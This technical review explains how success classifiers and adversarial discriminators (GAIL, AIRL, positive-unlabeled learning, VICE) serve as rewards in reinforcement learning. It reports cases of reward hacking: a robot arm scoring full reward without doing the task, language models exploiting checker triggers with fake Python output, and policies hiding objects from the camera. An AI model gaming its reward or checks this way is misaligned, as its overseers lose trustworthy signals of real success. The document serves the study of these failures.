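# Classifiers as reward functions in reinforcement learning, and the exploitation of their errors

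## How a classifier becomes a reward, and why its errors matter

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Each attempt earns a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Video games come with a score, but a task like folding a shirt doesn't, and writing one in code is surprisingly hard. Engineers therefore often use a *success classifier*, a model that takes an observation (such as a camera image) or a whole attempt and outputs the probability that the task was done. That probability serves as the reward. The method needs only examples of success and failure, which people can usually supply. But every classifier makes mistakes, and a search for high scores finds failures that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, along with real successes.

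*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a Berkeley robot arm whose task was to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier supplying the reward. After training, the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the arm had not completed the task. The arm had moved in a peculiar way that resembled none of the failures in the classifier's training set.

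A *false positive* is a failure that the classifier scores as success, and a *false negative* is a success that it scores as failure. *Classifier exploitation* occurs when the trained behavior earns high reward through false positives, as the arm's did. The *true objective* is what the designers want, measured without the classifier. For the arm, it was whether the object ended up on the marker.

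### Policy, reward and return

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, sets out the standard definitions. At each moment the robot receives a state observation *s*, such as an image and the position of its gripper, and takes an action *a*, such as moving the gripper. Training changes the *policy*, written π, which is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. After each action, the world moves to a new state, by dynamics that nobody needs to write down, and the reward function returns a number *r*(*s*, *a*).

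One attempt produces a string of rewards, and the *return* adds them up with a discount:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, averaged over starting positions and chance.

Many algorithms improve the policy by making a batch of attempts, comparing each return with the average, and raising the probability of the actions that led to above-average returns. The difference between a return and the average is called the *advantage*. Other algorithms, including the one in *SERL*, train a second network to estimate the future return of each action and shift the policy toward actions with high estimates. For a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and the return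 is a single score.

The algorithm optimizes only *r*, so the outcome depends on how well *r* represents the true objective. Programming *r* by hand is laborious in robotics. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), it can require building the same perception system that learning from raw images should have made unnecessary. Singh mentions thermal cameras that research teams installed just to track fluids. A classifier trained on labeled images replaces this engineering.

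### The recipe

The basic recipe is short. Collect observations of success and failure, fit a classifier to them, and run reinforcement learning on its output.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to collect training images for the classifier with little equipment. A person steered the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller, and clicked its button when the robot succeeded. Images from those moments were labelled 1 and all others 0. For some tasks, the team also recorded extra examples of images the classifier was likely to get wrong. Failures that closely resemble success are called *hard negatives*, and they matter out of proportion to their number.

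The classifier is trained by ordinary supervised learning. The same team put a small two-layer network on top of a pre-trained image model and trained it for 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log *p* for an image of success and −log(1 − *p*) for an image of failure, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. With enough data, minimizing it pushes *p* toward the real frequency of success among images that look alike, but this is guaranteed only for images like those in the training data. For other images, *p* depends on how the network extrapolates. *PAKT* (2026), a system for robot assembly, uses a separate classifier for each of its four tasks because success looks so different from one task to the next.

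The third step causes problems because reinforcement learning changes which images the classifier receives. Singh argues that the set of failures must cover every part of the space that the robot could visit. This is very hard to achieve because a task may have only a few ways to succeed and an enormous number of ways to fail, and before training nobody knows which failures the policy will produce. Luo and colleagues warn of the same problem, in which the classifier wrongly gives some states a high probability of success. A *frozen* classifier, which stays fixed while the policy trains against it, has only its original data to guard against these errors. The alternative is to keep retraining the classifier on the policy's attempts, which turns it into what the literature calls a discriminator.

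### From a probability to a reward

There are several ways to turn the classifier's output into a reward, and the choice affects how fast the learner improves and which kinds of classifier error it can exploit.

The simplest reward is *p* itself, which stays between 0 and 1 and is easy to read. But a better classifier can make this reward less useful for training, because a classifier that sharply separates success from failure outputs almost zero for nearly every failure. *MURAL* (2021) notes that the reward from ordinary success classifiers vanishes away from successful states, so it doesn't show whether a state lies on the way to success.

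Luo and colleagues use log *p* instead, which keeps the ranking of single states but spreads out the low scores. If three states score 0.001, 0.01 and 0.9, the reward under *p* rises by 0.009 from the first to the second and by 0.89 from the second to the third. Under log *p*, it rises by 2.3 and 4.5. Progress among failures now earns a meaningful reward, provided the classifier's tiny probabilities carry real information. They may not, since a network's outputs in that range can be mostly noise.

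The sign of the reward also matters, because rewards add up over time. Suppose an attempt ends on success, and the classifier gives 0.6 to a gripper that holds the object just above the marker. If the reward is *p*, hovering there for 100 steps earns 60 before discounting, while finishing at once earns about 1. If the reward is log *p*, which is never positive, hovering brings a penalty of about 0.5 per step, and finishing stops the penalties. But log *p* can also encourage failure, because knocking the object off the table stops the penalties too if it ends the attempt.

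The third option is a threshold. *PAKT* gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, marks an attempt as a success and ends it when the success probability at the latest step exceeds 0.6. A threshold gives the policy no guidance below the cutoff, so the policy needs some early successes, perhaps from human demonstrations, before it can learn. But the policy also gains nothing by raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95, which turns out to be a considerable advantage.

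### Random errors shrink the signal

With a threshold, a classifier's errors come down to two rates. Let *t* be the share of successes that it accepts (the true positive rate) and *f* the share of failures that it accepts (the false positive rate). Suppose also that acceptance depends on nothing except whether the attempt succeeded. Then the expected reward is

E[r] = f + (t − f) × correctness,

where correctness is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers for language-model output, use this formula as their basic model of error. A failure earns *f* on average and a success earns *t*. Comparing attempts with their average removes the constant *f*, and what remains is the gap *t* − *f*. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the signal has 70% of its full strength and points in the right direction. Averaged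 over many attempts, correctness becomes the policy's success rate, so the policy with the highest expected reward is still the one that succeeds most often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. They studied GRPO, a common algorithm for language models that samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If *b* is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplified model gives

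db/dt = −η × (t − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²,

with η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Everything on the right except *t* − *f* is positive, so the sign of *t* − *f* decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows the process. At zero the policy drifts. Below zero, wrong answers take over. Experiments in which they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same switch at zero. The equation also has a less comfortable feature: at *b* = 1 nothing moves. A policy that never succeeds gives even a perfect classifier nothing to reward.

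Training can withstand a lot of this kind of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs at a range of false positive and false negative rates. With 5% of each, the best average score on unit tests during training was 0.892. With 40% of each, it was 0.851. These runs share a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall tolerance is clear. But Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a fixed training budget in which random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

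According to the formula, a false positive and a false negative should do equal damage, but in practice false positives seem somewhat worse. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random in each direction and found that false positives slowed learning more. A likely reason is that success is rare at the start. If 1% of attempts succeed and the classifier accepts all of those plus 10% of the failures, then 1,000 attempts yield 10 deserved rewards and 99 undeserved ones. On average the updates still reinforce success, but the update from any single batch is mostly noise. However, the sweep in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* does not show that either kind of error is generally worse.

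### Errors the policy can bring about

All of this assumes that errors are independent of the policy's behavior, which is false for an image classifier. The same odd arm position produces much the same image and the same wrong score every time, and the policy controls the arm. Such an error is *systematic*, meaning that it depends on some property of the attempt, so the policy can produce it more or less often. The rate *f* therefore rises during training instead of staying constant.

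Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of random and systematic errors. They trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. With an error-free checker, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors delayed learning but, unlike systematic false positives, left the final result about the same.

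In one version, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Because almost every attempt earned the full reward, the reward no longer distinguished good answers from bad, and accuracy stalled at a mediocre level. In another version, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and went on to do mostly sound arithmetic, but when it was "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up a number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

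To explain the gap, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as how much better or worse than their group the outputs containing it score, on average, on the true objective. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if they tended to appear with bad answers, and to a plateau if they tended to appear with good ones. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded away, because correct answers were earning reward faster. So a false positive does harm only if the policy can learn to exploit it, which is not true of all false positives.

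A checker with a lower measured error rate can be worse to train against. The team changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it went worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the models toward consistent over- or underestimates.

Systematic false negatives are much milder, because a policy that gets no reward for one kind of correct answer shifts toward another kind. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One of the two models began answering in Chinese and kept improving. The other padded its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. A false negative becomes a serious obstacle when the policy cannot avoid it, for instance when the checker rejects every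 answer in a subject area.

These experiments used injected errors in a toy task, with triggers much more clearly defined than anything in a camera image. A robot also explores differently from a language model. Still, the experiments account for the Berkeley arm's behavior fairly well. Its classifier had a false positive that was rare or absent in the training images, that the arm could physically reach, and that was incompatible with doing the task.

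### The KL penalty and a worked example

A common brake on exploitation is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze this for language models. Write π₀ for the initial policy and π(*x*) for the probability that the new policy produces output *x*. Training then maximizes

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

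The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over outputs from the new policy, of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favors outputs that the old one rarely produced. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. If the classifier is imperfect, that output may well be a failure.

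With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two lines. Solving for the reward gives r(*x*) = β log(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) + β log Z. Putting that back into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

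*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects the result to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to earlier work in control theory. The solution has the same form wherever the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to human preferences and to correctness checks, and it applies equally to a classifier's score.

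The formula means that the optimal policy multiplies the initial policy's odds between any two outputs by exp(score difference/β). So 1/β measures how strongly training weights the classifier's score, and any fixed difference in score, however small, outweighs the initial odds when 1/β is large enough.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the initial policy's attempts are successes, which the classifier scores at 0.90. Another 2% are failures that look like successes, and they score slightly higher, at 0.95. The remaining 88% are plain failures, which score 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels 98% of attempts correctly. It accepts every success and only 2 failures in 90, so *t* − *f* is about 0.98, which is almost perfect by the standards of the random-error theory.

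Now use the raw score as the reward and compute the optimum at two levels of pressure.

| | Successes | Look-alike failures | Plain failures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.15 |
| 1/β = 5 | 72% | 19% | 9% | 0.83 |
| 1/β = 50 | 29% | 71% | under 1% | 0.94 |

At 1/β = 5, the classifier works as its designers hoped. Successes rise from 10% to 72%, mainly because the reweighting removes plain failures. Look-alikes also increase, but they started out one fifth as common as successes and have gained little on them. At 1/β = 50, no plain failures are left to remove, so the score can rise further only by replacing successes with look-alikes. The look-alikes' advantage of 0.05 multiplies their odds relative to successes by exp(2.5), or about 12, which makes them more common than successes.

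Successes peak at about 77%, when 1/β is a little above 7, and the look-alikes overtake them when 1/β is about 32. The mean score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the training reward would see steady improvement while the true objective rose and then fell. Experiments have since measured this pattern directly.

The form of the reward changes the outcome. If the reward is 1 when the classifier's score is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below, successes and look-alikes receive the same reward. The ratio of successes to look-alikes then stays at five to one however strong the optimization pressure, and successes level off at about 83%. With a threshold of 0.92, only look-alikes are rewarded. With log *p* as the reward, plain failures disappear even sooner, and successes are at 79% when 1/β is 5, but look-alikes still eventually outnumber successes, reaching about 75% when 1/β is 50.

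The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the policy can adjust the probability of each output separately. Physics limits the outcomes a robot's policy can choose, and a neural network's outputs share parameters, so raising the probability of one output also raises the probability of others. Because of this sharing, even a plain accept-or-reject reward may not keep the ratio constant.

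*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested such a reward on a neural policy, varying the initial share of hacks, which are wrong outputs that the checker accepts. When the share started at 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together throughout the experiment. At 30%, correctness began to fall partway through while acceptance kept rising. At 50%, correctness fell from the start.

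## Adversarial imitation: GAIL and AIRL

Adversarial imitation learning replaces the frozen classifier with a discriminator that keeps training as the policy learns. The positive examples are recordings of an expert, which may be a person steering a robot or an already trained policy. The negative examples come from the policy's latest behavior, so nobody has to think up failures in advance.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

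Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which an expert's behavior is optimal. Training on the recovered reward should then reproduce that behavior.

A simpler method, behavioral cloning, skips the reward and trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning usually needs a lot of data, because small mistakes carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes bigger mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids these compounding errors, but many of its algorithms are very slow because they solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

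Ho and Ermon proved that recovering a reward and then optimizing it amounts to matching the expert's *occupancy measure*, which is how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. So an algorithm can try to match these frequencies directly. Matching them exactly would be useless with only a few recordings of the expert, since the policy would have to avoid every state missing from the recordings. A classifier gives a less strict measure of the difference between the policy's frequencies and the expert's.

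### The loop

Their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator for a little while to separate these records from the expert's. Its output D is the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, which only swaps D and 1 − D.)
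3. Compute a reward from D at every step, so that looking like the expert pays, and improve the policy slightly.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained experts on the true reward, then hid that reward from the learner and gave it a few recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder physics tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning did better on Reacher, an arm-control task, where it needed fewer recordings than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as many attempts at the tasks as training on the true reward had.

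### What the discriminator measures

Let pE be the frequency with which the expert visits some state-action pair, and pπ the policy's frequency. With equal amounts of data from both, the discriminator's cross-entropy training maximizes, for each pair,

pE × log D + pπ × log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives pE/D = pπ/(1 − D), and so

D = pE/(pE + pπ).

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator, which leaves pE/pπ. Taking logs,

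log D − log(1 − D) = log(pE/pπ).

Suppose the expert spends 30% of its time in some state and the policy spends 10%. Then D = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the reward is log D − log(1 − D), the policy receives log 3, or about 1.1, for each visit. The reward shrinks as the policy visits more often, reaching 0 when the policy also spends 30% of its time there. If the policy spends 60% of its time there, the reward is log(1/2), or about −0.7.

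The discriminator's output measures whether the policy should do something more or less often than it does now. Unlike the output of a success classifier, it does not measure success separately. This gives it a built-in correction for exploitation. If the discriminator wrongly scores some failure at 0.9 and the policy starts producing that failure, the next round of training contains many copies of it, all labelled as the policy's, and the score falls.

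*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a frozen discriminator with one that keeps training alongside the policy, a language model learning to imitate a stronger model's answers. The policy began exploiting the frozen discriminator's errors after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the stronger model's style. No such exploitation appeared over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training.

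The drawback of the correction is that the final discriminator contains no reusable reward, because D is 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert.

### AIRL and rewards that outlast training

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep the reward. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

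D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the current policy takes action *a* in state *s*, a known number, and *f* is the network being fitted. The same algebra as before gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

The policy therefore trains on *f* plus a bonus for unlikely actions, which keeps its behavior varied. At the end of training D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(*f*) to equal the expert's action probabilities. If the expert in some state turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, *f* is log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right, a difference of about 1.4, even though D is the same for both actions.

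This *f* is still a poor reward for a changed environment, because it records which action was best in the expert's original environment. If the expert turned left because of a wall on the right, *f* rewards turning left even after someone has moved the wall.

This stems from an old ambiguity in inferring rewards from behavior. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ leaves the best policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel in pairs over an episode and every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't show which of the two rewards is the original. But a network that receives only the state and action can represent the added term only by encoding where each action led during training, so the terms no longer cancel when actions lead elsewhere.

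Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into two networks:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The *h* terms can absorb the ambiguous part of the learned reward, leaving *g* as the reward to keep. At the optimum, *g* provably equals the true reward plus a constant, but only under fairly demanding assumptions. The true reward must depend on the state alone, and taking a given action in a given state must always lead to the same next state. The expert must be optimal in a version of the problem that also rewards varied behavior. Finally, any two states must be connected by a chain of states in which each neighboring pair shares a possible predecessor. Otherwise, value could shift between *g* and *h* by a different amount in each unconnected group of states.

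For the transfer tests, the team learned a reward in one environment and trained a new policy on it in another. In one test a point had to reach a goal in a small maze after a wall had moved. Only AIRL with a state-only reward got there consistently. In another, a simulated four-legged "ant" had learned to run, and the team shrank and disabled its two front legs. Mean scores over five runs were:

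| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Old GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in no demonstration. This is good evidence that the reward captured "move forward" and not just the old gait, though the ant scored well under half of what was achievable. The comparison with GAIL is a little unfair, since GAIL leaves no reward function to retrain with. AIRL with a reward that could depend on actions is a fairer control, and it also failed to move the ant forward.

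The state-only restriction costs something where no transfer is needed. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running task, it cut AIRL's score from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

Later theoretical work drops the restriction and relies on more varied demonstrations instead. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers when the environment's dynamics change slightly, and a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers under any change in dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which environments to collect them in. The learning algorithm also affects transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse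 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends recovering the reward with a method that learns only from the current policy's data, then switching to one that reuses old data in the new environment.

### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

The added constant can change the reward's sign. As with success classifiers, the sign matters whenever the policy can influence an episode's length. The usual formulas for turning D into a reward also differ in sign.

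| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |

Most GAIL implementations use the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how this can favor delay, using an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. For these two behaviors, the optimal discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 to the step into the goal, and 0 to the step back. With natural logs and γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, about 1.78. The detour's return is about 2.44, because the step back has zero reward and the policy is rewarded twice for going from 1 to 2. The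 discriminator is optimal here, so the higher return for delay comes from the reward formula rather than a discriminator error.

The reward log D has the opposite bias, just as log *p* did. A clumsy policy with D near 0.1 gets about −2.3 per step, so its best option may be to end the episode at once by falling over. AIRL's reward, a difference of logs, can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the policy, so most rewards are negative and the policy again has an incentive to end the episode early.

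Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a policy can learn from the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step, and trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With no demonstrations and no learned reward, the policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioral cloning. A respectable score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

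The bias was a serious problem on tasks that required speed. When a simulated Kuka arm had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another, training with −log(1 − D) failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

The remedy is to learn a reward for the end of an episode instead of fixing it at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues added an artificial state that every finished episode enters and never leaves, marked it with an extra input, and had the discriminator score it like any other state. If the expert's episodes end at the goal and the policy's last longer, the discriminator classifies the artificial state as expert-like, so being in it earns a positive reward. With this change the arm learned both tasks quickly. The full method also reuses old data, which reduced the amount of practice needed by a factor of about ten on average.

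Some engineers instead choose a reward whose bias suits the task. *Push the Limit* (2026), on training a full-scale humanoid robot to sprint, reports that negative rewards for running style taught the policy to end episodes early. The engineers fixed this with a reward formula that never goes negative. This brings back the bonus for lasting longer, which does little harm for a robot that should stay upright but would be a poor choice for the Kuka arm.

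### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

The density ratio covers everything in the discriminator's input. For a camera image, that includes the lighting, the color of the gripper and the objects in the background. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why these irrelevant features become a bigger problem as training succeeds. A novice policy is easy to recognize by its behavior, but when that behavior approaches the expert's, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator relies on those. The policy can't change the background, so it receives a low reward whatever it does.

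The experiments demonstrating this used simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. Lifting a red block was easy. When two blocks irrelevant to the task were added, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations. A control experiment supports this explanation. Performance improved greatly when practice episodes started from the demonstrated layouts, because memorizing them no longer helped the discriminator.

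The remedy, called TRAIL, uses images that contain no task behavior. The first ten frames of each episode are enough, since the arm has barely moved. Whenever the discriminator separates the expert's early frames from the policy's with at least 50% accuracy, TRAIL reverses the training signal on those frames, so the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart. Both methods in the comparison also ended practice episodes early when the policy seemed to be succeeding, to keep successes out of the negative examples.

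| Best average reward in 12 hours | Without TRAIL's constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | about 30 | about 180 |

The constraint made little difference on the plain task but greatly improved performance on the cluttered one. That improvement depended on randomly distorting the training images. Without the distortions, TRAIL's score on the cluttered task dropped to about 10. TRAIL's discriminator generalized better to 25 demonstrations held back from training. It scored them much like the training demonstrations, while the unconstrained discriminator scored them below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them.

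General measures against overfitting don't replace the constraint. The discriminator needs the blocks' positions to detect a lift, and a generic penalty on its complexity carries no information about which blocks matter. The early frames supply that information, but only for differences visible before the task begins. They don't show lighting that drifts during an episode.

### Policy data that already contains successes

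Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trace the problem to GAIL's labeling of all the policy's data as negative. This is reasonable at first, but once the policy succeeds half the time, the discriminator is trained to reject those successes. Xu and Denil instead treat the policy's data as *unlabeled*, a mixture of successes and failures with no record of which is which.

Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss from labelling the whole mixture negative is η times the loss on its successes plus 1 − η times the loss on its failures. Only the failures should carry that label. Expert data can stand in for the successes, so subtracting its contribution leaves an estimate for the failures alone. The discriminator then minimizes

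η × L₁(expert) + max(−β, L₀(policy) − η × L₀(expert)),

where L₁ is the average loss when the correct answer is "success" and L₀ the average loss when it is "failure". A true loss can't be negative, so the max, with a small tolerance β, stops a flexible network from pushing the estimate far below zero.

The effect is clearest at the optimum, where, ignoring the max, the new discriminator outputs D = η × pE/pπ, capped at 1. Suppose half of the policy's attempts match the expert's and the other half fail in ways the expert never does. A state on the successful route then has pπ = 0.5 × pE. GAIL's discriminator gives it 0.67, and the new one, with η = 0.5, gives it 1. But if every attempt succeeds and η is still 0.5, the new discriminator's output falls to 0.5, the same as GAIL's. So η should rise during training, as Xu and Denil acknowledge, though they kept it fixed.

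Xu and Denil tested the positive-unlabeled version of GAIL on simulated tasks with rewards computed from camera images. On a walking task, every version came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL never learned without image distortions and learned something with them, while the positive-unlabeled version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the positive-unlabeled version beat GAIL by a wide margin without reaching the best possible performance. During the lifting runs, GAIL's discriminator rejected more and more of the held-out demonstrations, while the positive-unlabeled discriminator accepted all of them and still rejected nearly all held-out failures. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was too low and as a success when η was too high. Xu and Denil found by trial that 0.5 worked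 best for lifting. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same correction and also fixes η at 0.5.

The same correction can protect an ordinary reward model. Xu and Denil trained one on states labelled with their true rewards, and policies exploited it. One policy dropped the object it was lifting while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. Another hid all the blocks it was supposed to stack from the camera. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped only briefly on the walking task. They then trained a positive-unlabeled discriminator to recognize states like those in the labelled data, and set the reward to zero for all other states. With this change, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The discriminator detects unfamiliar states rather than wrong predictions,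 so it would miss a false positive in a state that looks familiar.

All these methods need recordings of the expert at work, whereas VICE, a related method, needs only examples of the finished result.

### Whether the discriminator stays informative

A discriminator that separates the policy's behavior from the expert's perfectly can stop guiding the policy, because every action the policy tries gets much the same low score. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this failure in adversarial motion priors, a method related to GAIL for producing realistic movement. It also reports a test in which the policy was paused while the discriminator kept training. The rewards still varied widely, although the policy's behavior had not changed.

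The opposite failure is a discriminator that barely separates expert behavior from the policy's. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL to play Klask, a tabletop game in which players steer magnetic pegs to hit a ball. They then varied the distance between peg and ball and recorded the discriminator's output. The discriminator correctly rated shorter distances as more expert-like, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. Under the reward −log(1 − D), distance therefore changed the reward by less than 0.05 per step, on top of a constant 0.69. The policy drifted to the center of the board and played passively. A perfect imitator would also produce outputs near 0.5, so the output alone isn't enough to distinguish success from failure.

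Sohm and colleagues are not sure that the narrow range was to blame. Their GAIL policy could move its peg up to five times as fast as the expert, and it moved at maximum speed on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator's output may have depended mainly on speed and only slightly on position.

Part of the trouble may lie in the formula that converts D into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose 200 formulas and tested each by training a policy with it. The winner, with *x* = log(pE/pπ), was

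0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1).

The new formula's reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for near-random behavior. At D = 0.1 it is 0.001, compared with 0.11 for −log(1 − D). The formula raised scores by 12.5% over GAIL on the game used for the search, and it did better on most measures in games and control tasks outside the search. But its advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularized. It beat GAIL under three of five schemes and lost under the other two, one of which was no regularization.

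High scores also cause problems, because the reward −log(1 − D) has no upper bound. At D = 0.999 the reward is 6.9, so one overconfident output can dominate an update. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes capping the reward as a fix.

Discriminators can also be flat in language-model training. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that a common training objective, which only trains the discriminator to score the stronger model's answer above the policy's, favors giving all of the policy's answers to a prompt nearly the same score. Policy training compares those answers with one another, so a little noise can reverse their order when their scores are nearly equal.

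Other work tries to keep the discriminator from fitting only the latest policy. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps older answers among the negative examples to stabilize the reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also stores old examples, updates the discriminator several times per policy update, and caps rewards, on the grounds that an undertrained discriminator is noisy and exploitable. So retraining the discriminator protects against exploitation only if it keeps up with changes in the policy.

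According to *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), policies can settle on a few motions that reliably fool the discriminator and ignore the rest of the expert's range, even though the density ratio implies that an overused motion should lose its reward. *Push the Limit* counters this narrowing with a separate discriminator for each skill.

A healthier-looking discriminator does not guarantee a better policy. *TAD* (2026) applies adversarial imitation to robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. A combination of changes made the discriminator's outputs less extreme and left its accuracy at about 0.78, well above chance but not perfect. The robot's success rate was 26.2%, about the same as before adversarial training. In another run, the rewards were random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%. That peak isn't comparable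 with the 26.2% because it came from practice attempts with randomly sampled actions, but it shows that success can rise temporarily without any signal from the discriminator.

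## VICE: learning from examples of the outcome

GAIL and AIRL need recordings of the whole task, so someone or something must already be able to do it. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs only examples of the finished state, such as images of an object at its goal. VICE keeps retraining its discriminator, as GAIL does, but the policy must learn for itself how to reach the outcome. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that people can supply such examples even for tasks they don't know how to solve. A person can use two arms to arrange a scene that a one-armed robot must later produce.

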